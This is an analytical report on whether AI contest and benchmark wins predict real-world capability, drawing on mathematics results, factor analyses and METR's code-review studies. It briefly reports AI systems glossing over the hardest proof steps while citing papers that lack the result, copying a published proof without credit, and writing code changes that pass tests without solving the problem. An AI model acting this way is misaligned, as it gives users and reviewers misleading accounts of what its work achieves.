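The AtCoder finals offer a closer look at autonomy, because spectators could watch the system fail as well as succeed.

In the 2025 optimisation final, entrants had to move robots across a grid to their destinations with as few commands as possible. They could move robots individually or in groups, and add walls before the robots set off. *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'* (홍, 2026), a Korean newspaper profile of the winner, explains how Przemysław Dębiak beat OpenAI's model. Dębiak, who competes as Psyho and once helped build OpenAI Five, thought ten hours was too short to design the groups, routes and walls all at once. He put the robots in a single group, sent it along a fixed route, and spent his time improving the walls. At the end, he individually moved any robots that had missed their destinations.

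The model led for much of the day, but Dębiak finished about 9.5% ahead of it, according to the scores in GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*, and was the only human to beat it. His best decision was to replace the problem with a simpler one, which is about as close to structuring a problem as a contest allows. He warned against drawing firm conclusions from one event and said the AI's ability to try many changes at once was a real advantage.

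An OpenAI spokesperson told GovTech that such events test how well models plan over long periods and improve by trial and error. The model's ten unattended hours are good evidence of improvement by trial and error, since it kept working and improving throughout, which agents in 2023 could rarely do. They are weaker evidence of long-range planning, because an optimisation contest makes it unusually easy to work alone for a long time. The entrant has a usable answer almost from the start and can tell from the score whether each change helped. In an ordinary project, an agent that misunderstood its instructions in the first hour might work just as steadily on the wrong task until the tenth.

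The 2026 optimisation final had one problem and ran over two days, with no submissions overnight, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*. Dębiak roughly guessed, speaking to Understanding AI, that people would have needed several extra days of work to catch up with the AI.

The algorithm final followed the next day. OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter that division in 2025. Borys Minaiev, a former collegiate champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the livestream that in tests on earlier finals the system had typically solved every problem in under an hour. The Decoder reports that it handled the first three problems in much the same way. It then got stuck on the last two, which Minaiev said were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. After two hours of failed attempts it had solved neither, though no human had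 solved more than one problem by then. The system solved the fourth problem after about three hours and the fifth, which no human solved, later in the day.

Dębiak, who was following along, concluded that AI had moved past the stage where it either finds a solution quickly or is completely helpless. This seems right, and it matters for autonomy. A system that succeeds quickly or not at all is easy to supervise, because someone can check on it after an hour and take over if it has failed, but a system that can still succeed in the fourth hour may be worth leaving alone.

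It is less clear how the system used those hours. It might have followed one long argument through several dead ends, learning from each, or started afresh many times until an attempt happened to work, as a small harness for scaling up computing would allow. The score would be the same either way, but only the first approach would help much with a job too long to restart.

In either case, the system's persistence depended partly on the judge's quick verdicts. If AtCoder had accepted wrong programs and customers had found the faults a month later, the system might have stopped after its first attempt. A fairer test of persistence would hide the verdicts and check whether the system kept working on the problems it hadn't yet solved.

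### Olympiad skill and research skill

Mathematics is a rare case where an inference from a contest win can be checked, because people stated their doubts in 2025 and the answer came within about a year.

Riehl's essay argued against extrapolating from olympiads to research, where a problem can take years rather than hours. She quoted Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who arrived at Cambridge with an olympiad gold medal and was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". When she asked chatbots about her own field, their answers were usually right on standard topics and subtly wrong at the frontier. Every model she tried made the same mistake of treating a kind of infinite-dimensional structure as if it behaved like the ordinary version.

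This position was reasonable because, although Olympiad scores predict research careers among humans, a machine might lack whatever else the medallists have. Riehl was also reporting what the models of 2025 did.

One early measure was FrontierMath, the research group Epoch AI's set of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in the top tier, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for a successor in spring 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for the model released that September.

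OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, but its models did no better on those. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the problems that Epoch had held back, a difference that could be due to chance. The benchmark's more serious limitation is that somebody already knew the answer to every problem.

First Proof came closer to research. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians published ten questions that had come up in their own work (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). Anyone could try them with any AI system, and nobody could check how much help the systems had. OpenAI said it had used limited human supervision and had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked fruitful. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls this strictly against the rules.

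*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which the organisers ran themselves. Ten mathematicians or small groups supplied problems they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The organisers loaded four AI systems onto their own rented servers, gave them the problems, and collected the answers within 24 hours, with no interaction in between. Thirty expert referees then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

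Seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one system. The best system, from a team at ETH Zurich, solved six. It used a harness in which chatbots from three companies vetted and improved ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without a harness came third.

Nature headlined its report *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). The headline is a little unfair to the models. Each human had picked a problem in their own speciality and had already solved it, with no time limit. The expert on Möbius bands, for example, did not have to solve the problem on stochastic differential equations. The organisers had also tried the problems beforehand on several public models, with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the final ten. Only public models could enter, so the companies' strongest unreleased models took no part.

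Several years before First Proof, Richard Schwartz proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to make a Möbius band, settling a question that had been open for almost 50 years. For First Proof, he restated the problem for a different kind of surface so that no system could simply cite his theorem. He said in advance that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof. Some copied his terminology and even his labels without citing him.

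Human working time, which is used to measure time horizons, was a poor guide to how hard these problems were for AI systems. One system correctly proved a result about randomly disturbed heat flow that had taken a group of specialists four or five weeks. It used a route that the problem's setters hadn't, and the referees were impressed. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry that its author, Larry Guth, had solved in about two weeks, using a third of his working time. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything already in the literature.

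Referees also repeatedly noticed that the systems proved the routine parts in meticulous detail but hurried over the hardest step, sometimes calling it a standard argument or citing a paper that didn't contain the result. One might expect this from a model that had learned to produce convincing proofs without a reliable check on them, although students do it too.

### Open problems

A fair summary in June 2026 would have been that AI could do some research mathematics, mostly close to existing work, but that summary went out of date very quickly.

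In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still described AI's greatest mathematical successes as answers to questions left by one man, Paul Erdős. The same month, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the company said each solution cost under $2,000 but didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A writer at Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems it tried. In September, an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize.

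In October, OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 open problems, a success rate of roughly 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the results settle their problem completely and another 27% settle special cases. The results cover most broad areas of mathematics, so the success was not limited to Erdős's questions. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

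Some of the proofs also applied ideas far from where they were first used. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, replacing a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". In June the systems had done best by adapting a proof of nearly the same theorem. Sauer's example still starts from published work, but recognising that such work applies is much of what mathematicians mean by insight.

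On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Famous successes could still be a biased sample, as could the contest results that companies choose to announce. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best answer to this concern. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many have been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Because the ranking depends on what mathematicians had written about, no company could raise the count by choosing easier problems.

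Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the previous decade. This also makes it hard to dismiss the AI results as lucky searches in which a computer tries cases until one breaks the rule.

The people who extrapolated from olympiad medals to research mathematics were right, at least about proving theorems, and it happened sooner than most of them expected. More of the same methods could close the gap between a five-hour contest problem and one that had been open for fifty years, even though the gap had looked like a difference in kind. This doesn't show that the medals were good evidence of the later success, let alone its cause, because the models of late 2026 are much stronger than those of 2025 and had far more training.

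### What people still supplied

A contest entrant gets a problem, an assurance that it has a solution, and a deadline. Open problems come without that assurance, and some of the 4,000 may be false as stated or impossible to settle. Working on them still has other advantages of a contest.

People chose the problems. Mathematicians had already judged OpenAI's 4,000 questions and djbinder's 100 worth asking, and had stated most of them exactly. That judgement took a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is important because generations of mathematicians found that other results depended on it.

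The amount of human guidance after that varied widely. Alpöge has described steering the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude got well ahead of him near the end. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that people and the model prepared the manuscripts for the ten August results together. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that almost all of the October results came from one agent and one prompt. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of those results, so outsiders can't see how much help the other prompts contained.

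The clearest case of a machine working alone concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that computer scientists use to measure how hard other problems are. Given a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", the task is to decide whether any choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Trying every choice takes time that doubles with each extra letter. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method that avoids this exponential growth, and reports that an internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October with no human input. The method disproved a long-held assumption that exponential growth was unavoidable, on which researchers had built many other results. OpenAI's AI refuted the assumption separately, with a computer-checked proof.

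The 3-SAT result shows that AI can have an important mathematical idea without a human partner. In the terms used earlier for autonomy, the model ran unattended and must have recovered from whatever went wrong along the way. It didn't have to work out what would count as success, because the question was decades old and had a precise answer. It also didn't have to obtain resources, because Anthropic supplied the computers.

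### How much rests on checking

Checking was used in these results during training, to sort good attempts from bad ones, and to convince others afterwards. Alpöge's proof is an example of the last use. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, the proof-checking language that AlphaProof used. No person could have refereed that in a lifetime, but the Lean community certified it the next day, and a version of 76,000 lines followed within the week. In most other fields, an answer that long would have been useless, however good, because no one could have checked it.

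Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't check that the statement expresses the question mathematicians meant to ask, so a person still has to read the statement. For a famous conjecture, that takes a page or two of careful reading, but with an instruction like "make our hospital safer", most of the problem would be writing the statement.

Sorting correct arguments from incorrect ones may matter even more. A 9% success rate would be unacceptable in a consultant, but it is very good in mathematics because failed attempts do little harm and someone can tell them apart from the successes. Without that sorting, OpenAI would have had about 4,000 plausible arguments and would not have known which 372 to publish.

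On the other hand, the models can't have relied on formal checkers alone, because only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate. In the first few days OpenAI withdrew three of the 372 results and repaired 14, a rate that Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. If the other 58% were mostly nonsense, OpenAI would have withdrawn far more. Compared with the referees' complaints in June, this suggests that the models had become much better at judging their own proofs when these were written in ordinary mathematical prose.

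That is the most interesting sign in the record of how AI might handle less structured work, because a model that can tell when its own argument fails has less need of an outside judge. But the model learned this in mathematics, where a claim is eventually either proved or not, and where developers had plenty of settled cases to train on. Epoch AI has made this dependence explicit in a newer collection, *Open Problems*, which contains only unsolved problems for which a program can check any proposed solution.

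The usefulness of a mathematical result is harder to check than its correctness. Mathematicians can often settle within days whether a proof is right, but they may need decades to learn whether the question was worth asking. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results, although he had no doubt that people who understood the ideas would find some. The organisers of First Proof hold that finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks matters at least as much as proving theorems, but they tested only proofs because they had no concrete proposal for measuring the rest.

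## Statistics: whether scores on different tests rise together

Mathematicians could check directly whether AI's skill at olympiad problems extended to research, because they had thousands of open problems to try. Few other fields have anything similar, so researchers often use a less direct method. They give many models many tests and check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the others. If this holds for almost all tests, a contest win is evidence of how well a model would do at work the contest didn't test, as a medal is for people.

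### The factor model

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who scored well on one mental test tended to score well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single general ability contributed to all of them. Factor analysis, which grew out of this idea, splits each score into two parts:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is model $i$'s score on test $j$, $g_i$ is the model's general ability, and $e_{ij}$ is everything specific to that test, including luck. The test's loading, $\lambda_j$, measures how strongly the test depends on general ability. Scores and abilities each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

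On that scale, the correlation between two tests is the average of one score times the other. Multiplying out the two sums gives four terms. Three of them average to zero if the specific parts are unrelated to each other and to general ability. The remaining one gives

$$r_{jk} = \lambda_j \lambda_k.$$

Suppose a programming contest has a loading of 0.9, and a messier task, such as planning an office move, has a loading of 0.6. Their correlation is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the contest score explains about 29% (0.54²) of the variation in how well models plan the move. If scores follow a bell curve, whichever of two random models did better in the contest would also plan the move better about 68% of the time. That is better than chance, but it would be a poor basis for choosing a model.

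Analysts can't observe general ability or the loadings, so they estimate the loadings from the correlations. If a third test has a loading of 0.8, it correlates 0.72 with the contest and 0.48 with the office move. From the three correlations alone, analysts could calculate the contest's loading as $\sqrt{0.54 \times 0.72 / 0.48} = 0.9$. With more tests, one set of loadings rarely fits every correlation, and analysts use the misfit to judge whether they need a second factor.

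A squared loading is the share of a test's variation that comes from general ability. The average share for these three tests is about 60%, and many studies report this kind of average. Other studies use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. This method doesn't separate the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each, so its percentages aren't strictly comparable with average squared loadings.

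A high correlation also doesn't show that models are good at both tasks. If three models score 40%, 60% and 80% in a contest and 1%, 2% and 3% on messy work, the correlation is perfect even though all three do very badly at the work.

### One large factor

Early analyses of language models found different numbers of factors. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in the scores of 29 models, which the *ADELE technical blog* lists as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor explained about 66% of the variation, and that the first component typically explains 40–60% in people. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that three components captured about 97% of the variation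 among base models, which have had no extra training to follow instructions.

Later studies mostly agree that one factor dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten tests and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation. Every test had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, which implies a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that the first factor explained almost 70% of the variation, with up to two smaller factors. The number of factors found depends partly on the rule for counting a factor as real, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used a looser rule and found eight.

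*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the study closest to the question of contests and work. It used 12 tests and 96 configurations of recent models, where a configuration is a model at one setting of reasoning effort. Four of the tests imitate paid work or the use of software tools, including OpenAI's GDPval, which consists of tasks from 44 occupations. The average correlation between tests was 0.79, and the four work-like tests did not form a separate factor. When Zhu held out one work-like test at a time, a simple average of the other eleven scores predicted 77% of the variation in scores on the held-out test.

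This is the best statistical evidence that models that are good at test problems also tend to be good at work. But the eleven predictors included the other three work-like tests, and even a work-like test gives the model a task that someone else has defined. Zhu leaves open whether the scores predict performance on real professional tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most models have taken only a few of the available tests, so a plain average would reward those that took easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, gets around this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, in which a model's expected score is

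$$\sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons, with difficulty estimated from the scores instead of from human working time. The index now combines 41 tests, and Epoch AI has scaled it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

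Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't capture everything a model can do, but they found the simplification useful. The index explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual tests that had enough data. A contest is like a single test, so a broad index should usually be a better guide to a model's other abilities than a contest win is.

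Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the single number leaves out. The first component explained about half the variation in scores. The second was only borderline significant, and it separated models good at acting as agents from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 were at the agent end. Several OpenAI models, including GPT-5, were at the other end.

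The article describes two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise all the scores together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. The scores would look much the same in both worlds. A contest win would be good evidence of other abilities in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would mainly show that the developer had worked on contests.

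Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claude models have since become much better at mathematics, but the scores alone don't show whether Anthropic put more work into it or the models improved generally.

### Newer models do better at everything

The main objection to all these correlations is that they mix models of different ages. Suppose half the models in a sample are old and average 30% on each of two tests, while the other half are new and average 70%. Within each half, scores on each test have a standard deviation of five points, and scores on one test are unrelated to scores on the other. The correlation across the whole sample is still 0.94, but someone comparing two new models could not use their scores on the first test to predict which would do better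 on the second.

In real samples, newer models show a strong tendency to be more capable. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between estimated capability and release date across 757 models. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between scores on different tests, and warns that this correlation tends to be higher when the models' release dates vary widely.

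Model size can have the same effect. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found that scores on a mathematics test and a reasoning test correlated at about 0.5 across 4,576 models, but at −0.64 within a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to size, since larger models were better at both.

Three studies have tried to remove the trend by predicting each score from a model's date or size, then analysing the difference between the actual and predicted scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) adjusted for size. Krakauer and Zhu each adjusted for date.

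| Study | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Date | Average correlation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer | Date | First component's share of all variation | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Date | First factor's share of the variation that tests have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The general factor shrinks but doesn't disappear. Zhu's estimate of the drop is very uncertain, with an interval running from a slight increase to a 33-point fall.

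It would be better to compare only models released within a few months of each other, but good estimates for large groups of such models are hard to find. Krakauer divided the years from 2019 to 2025 into four periods and found that the first component explained 79%, 92%, 80% and 64% of the variation on four tests. The drop to 64% might mean that models became more specialised once developers began training them to reason at length. But the periods contained only three, eight, seven and four models, and with three models the first component has to explain at least half the variation, whatever the scores are.

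Models with similar scores can rank in a different order on different tests. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B beat an older coding model of the same size at repairing software but did substantially worse at completing code. Much stronger models still tended to do better on most tasks.

Whether to remove the trend depends on the question. Someone asking whether AI is getting better at messy work as it wins more contests should keep it, because the improvement is real. Removing the trend weakens the correlation, but is the right choice when comparing this year's winner with the runner-up.

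### The AssetOpsBench contest

In the 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge, doing well on the public problems didn't predict doing well on hidden ones. The contest asked teams to improve AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment, such as chillers. Teams changed how the agent divided a job into steps in the planning track, and how it carried out those steps in the execution track. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compared each team's best score on 11 public scenarios with its score on 11 hidden ones about unfamiliar types of equipment.

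The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 across 20 entries for planning and −0.13 across 13 entries for execution. In execution, the public leader fell from 72.73 on the public test to 45.45 on the hidden one, while two teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64. Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores did not predict hidden performance.

Thirteen entries are too few to establish whether scores on different tests rise together. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from roughly −0.65 to 0.5, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, zero or moderately positive. The sample correlation would have had to reach about 0.55 to be distinguishable from zero. The scores were also coarse, with only five different public values among the 13 entries. The leader's fall is equivalent to solving three fewer scenarios out of 11.

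Every entry also used the same Llama model, so the contest compared harnesses rather than models. Two harnesses for one model may differ by only a few lines of code that help in some scenarios and not others, so there is less reason to expect a general factor among harnesses than among models. The result is a good reason to test contest winners on hidden problems of a new kind, but it is very weak evidence that contest scores are uninformative.

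### Construct validity

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what people use it to measure. A programming contest is a valid measure of skill at programming contests, but using it to measure skill at software engineering requires further evidence. A 2025 review of 445 AI tests, which Zhu cites, found that only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity.

Psychologists check whether scores on tests of the same ability correlate with one another, and whether they correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied both checks to 53 models and 56 tests. Scores on reasoning tests correlated with scores on knowledge tests about as strongly as they did with each other, so the two labels didn't distinguish separate abilities. Scores on one popular test of social bias correlated more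 with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. One question in it is which of two people is strong, when the text mentions only that they both go to the gym. A model may name the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. The tests were scored by multiple choice, exact matching of a written answer, or marking by another language model. The main findings held separately for models from before and after October 2024, so they aren't just a result of the long-term trend.

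Scores on two automatically graded tests may rise together partly because both tests reward a precise answer in the expected form, which is a problem for anyone extrapolating from contests. A client who receives a report also cares about other things, such as whether it answers the right question, and the correlation between two contests doesn't measure those.

### Contests and messy work on the same models

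To estimate the correlation between contest scores and scores on messy work, researchers need models that have been scored on both, and there are far too few. Estimating a correlation of about 0.5 to within 0.1 takes roughly 200 models. The contest wins since 2025 come from a handful of systems, some of them unreleased or running in special harnesses that nobody has tried on ordinary work.

Tests that imitate work are a partial substitute. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, built tests for particular occupations and found that they predicted GDPval scores better than general tests did. But they evaluated only ten models and used a language model to do the marking. Expensive tests of this kind also tend to be run on a select group of models. Of Zhu's 548 configurations, 421 had taken enough tests to be included, and only 103 of those had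 scores on all three of the less common work-like tests. Correlations within a select group can be misleading, as with the contest winners an employer has already hired.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) measured real work. In June 2026, a US export-control order made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on a test of software repair. Hua followed 297 of these developers and measured the share of their proposed code changes that became part of a project within a week. Access to Fable 5 raised that share by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

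The design is excellent because the same people worked with both models and didn't choose when to switch. The measure is much weaker. About 93% of the developers' changes were already being accepted before Fable 5 came out, so the share had little room to rise. In a sample that Hua examined, the person who proposed the change had also approved it 95% of the time. A better model might have written clearer code or saved its user hours without affecting the share of changes accepted.

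## Controlled comparisons of automatic scoring with expert judgement

Hua's study could not show whether an independent expert would have approved the developers' code. A more direct way to check whether test scores overstate a model's usefulness is to score one piece of work automatically, then ask an expert whether it is good enough to use. The model, the task and the answer are the same both times, so any difference comes from the scoring.

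Contests and most AI tests use verifiable tasks, but a lot of professional work consists of judgement tasks, whose results only experts can assess, or which nobody can assess until much later. Software is the easiest field in which to compare automatic scoring with expert judgement, because a program can test a code change in minutes and the people responsible for the code can also judge it.

### Code changes that passed their tests

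SWE-bench Verified is a popular test made from 500 real problems in 12 open-source software projects. An AI agent gets a description of the problem and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a change to solve it. The agent succeeds if its change passes tests written by the developer who originally fixed the problem.

In a real project, passing automatic tests isn't enough. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project's code, reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the project. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the tests rejected good work, which they rarely did. The agents used five models, from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude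 Sonnet 4.5, and the reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a change.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they approved 68%. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate got an adjusted score of 50%.

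Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

The standard error on the adjusted gap was 2.7 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap, but its size is less certain than that because METR treated the 68% approval rate for human changes as exact, although it comes from 47 changes. By a standard approximation, the maintainers' true approval rate for such work could be between about 55% and 81%, which would put the average gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would have raised the 68% and made the models look worse by comparison.

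METR also asked the maintainers how close each change was to something they would merge. About 85% of the human-written changes were at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every change that reached this 80% level as a success, the models' scores were still only about half of what the automatic tests gave them. This suggests that fussiness about the last few details doesn't fully explain the gap.

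### Why the maintainers said no

Some rejected changes passed the tests but had bugs or didn't solve the problem. Others fixed the problem but broke something elsewhere in the project. Many worked but were badly written, for instance long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions.

These faults imply very different things about a contest winner. A change that passes the tests without solving the problem shows that the tests were incomplete, and a contest's hidden tests could also miss a case. Contest judges have no reason to care about the project's conventions, because nobody will have to maintain a contest entry.

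The mix of faults changed from model to model. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of changes that the maintainers approved rose a great deal, but so did the share that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. The next model, Claude Opus 4, gained little in approvals, but many of its failures were only in code quality, whereas the earlier model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of the Anthropic models.

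METR does not present the gap as a limit on what the models could do. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human developer normally receives comments from a maintainer, revises the change and resubmits it. A comment such as "use the function we already have for this" might have been enough for some agents. METR also expects better prompts to resolve many of the complaints about quality.

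The conditions were unrealistic in other ways, some of which helped the agents. The maintainers would normally insist on tests, but they ignored missing ones because nobody had asked the agents to write any. However, the maintainers also had to work without the automatic checks that run on a live project. The study covers only 95 of the 500 problems, and its newest model came out more than a year ago, in September 2025.

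### Repairing an almost finished change

METR's *Research Update*, an earlier study from August 2025, estimated how much work a code change still needs after it passes its tests. It used 18 tasks from two large software projects, whose maintainers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji, which is harder than it sounds because computers often store one emoji as several characters. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the tests.

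The agent passed the tests 38% of the time. This is close to METR's time-horizon estimate that the model would succeed at about half of one-hour tasks. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's changes closely and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Each had at least three of five kinds of fault, ranging from wrong core functionality to missing documentation.

Only four of the 15 changes had passed the tests, so the finding that none was good enough to merge is weaker evidence than it sounds. If half of all changes that passed were good enough to merge, a sample of four would still contain no good ones about 6% of the time. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. One didn't do its main job correctly despite passing the tests.

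METR's staff estimated that someone would need an average of 26 minutes per change to make these four fit to merge, and 42 minutes per change across all 15. They call the estimates very rough, and they were not maintainers of either project. The 26 minutes is about a third of the time the original work took. An agent that leaves a third of the work saves its user some time if the user can quickly see what is missing, but if finding out takes an hour, the user would have been faster without the agent.

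The two studies are not strictly comparable because the 2025 tasks were much bigger. Their human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. Both projects were also old and large, with hundreds of contributors, and needed strict rules about documentation and style. Those rules may not matter to a researcher who wants a script to draw one graph.

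### Whether developers got faster

METR took those 18 tasks from a trial it had published a month earlier, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

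The result surprised METR, because the best models of the time could complete 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. One possible explanation is that code can pass automatic tests without meeting maintainers' standards. The developers had to bring each change up to their project's standard, so the time they spent checking and repairing the AI's code counted against the AI.

Knowledge of the project is another factor. METR measures human working times using contractors who are new to the code, and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. The developers in the trial had worked on their projects for years, so they were probably much faster, and an agent that could match a new hire was less useful to them.

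The trial is now mainly of historical interest because it tested the tools of early 2025. METR started a second trial that August, and the estimates it reported in February 2026 suggested a speedup instead of a slowdown. Developers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

METR didn't trust the new figures either. By then many developers disliked working without AI so much that they declined to take part, or withheld the tasks they most wanted it for. Those are probably the tasks on which AI saves the most time, so leaving them out makes the measured benefit too small. The follow-up gives some reason to think the slowdown had ended, but not a reliable estimate of how much faster developers had become. Their reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that they found it useful, though the first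 trial showed that developers can be badly wrong about how useful it is.

### Longer tasks in METR's November update

Automatic scores kept rising throughout this period. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), its old task collection had become too easy to measure the best models, since most of the tasks took people eight hours or less. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported results on a new collection with much longer tasks. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase them about tenfold in a year. METR had found a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025.

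The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. Timing skilled people on such long tasks is expensive. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that, for the previous collection of tasks, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But people differ a lot in how long they take, and an error as large as that variation across all the tasks would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

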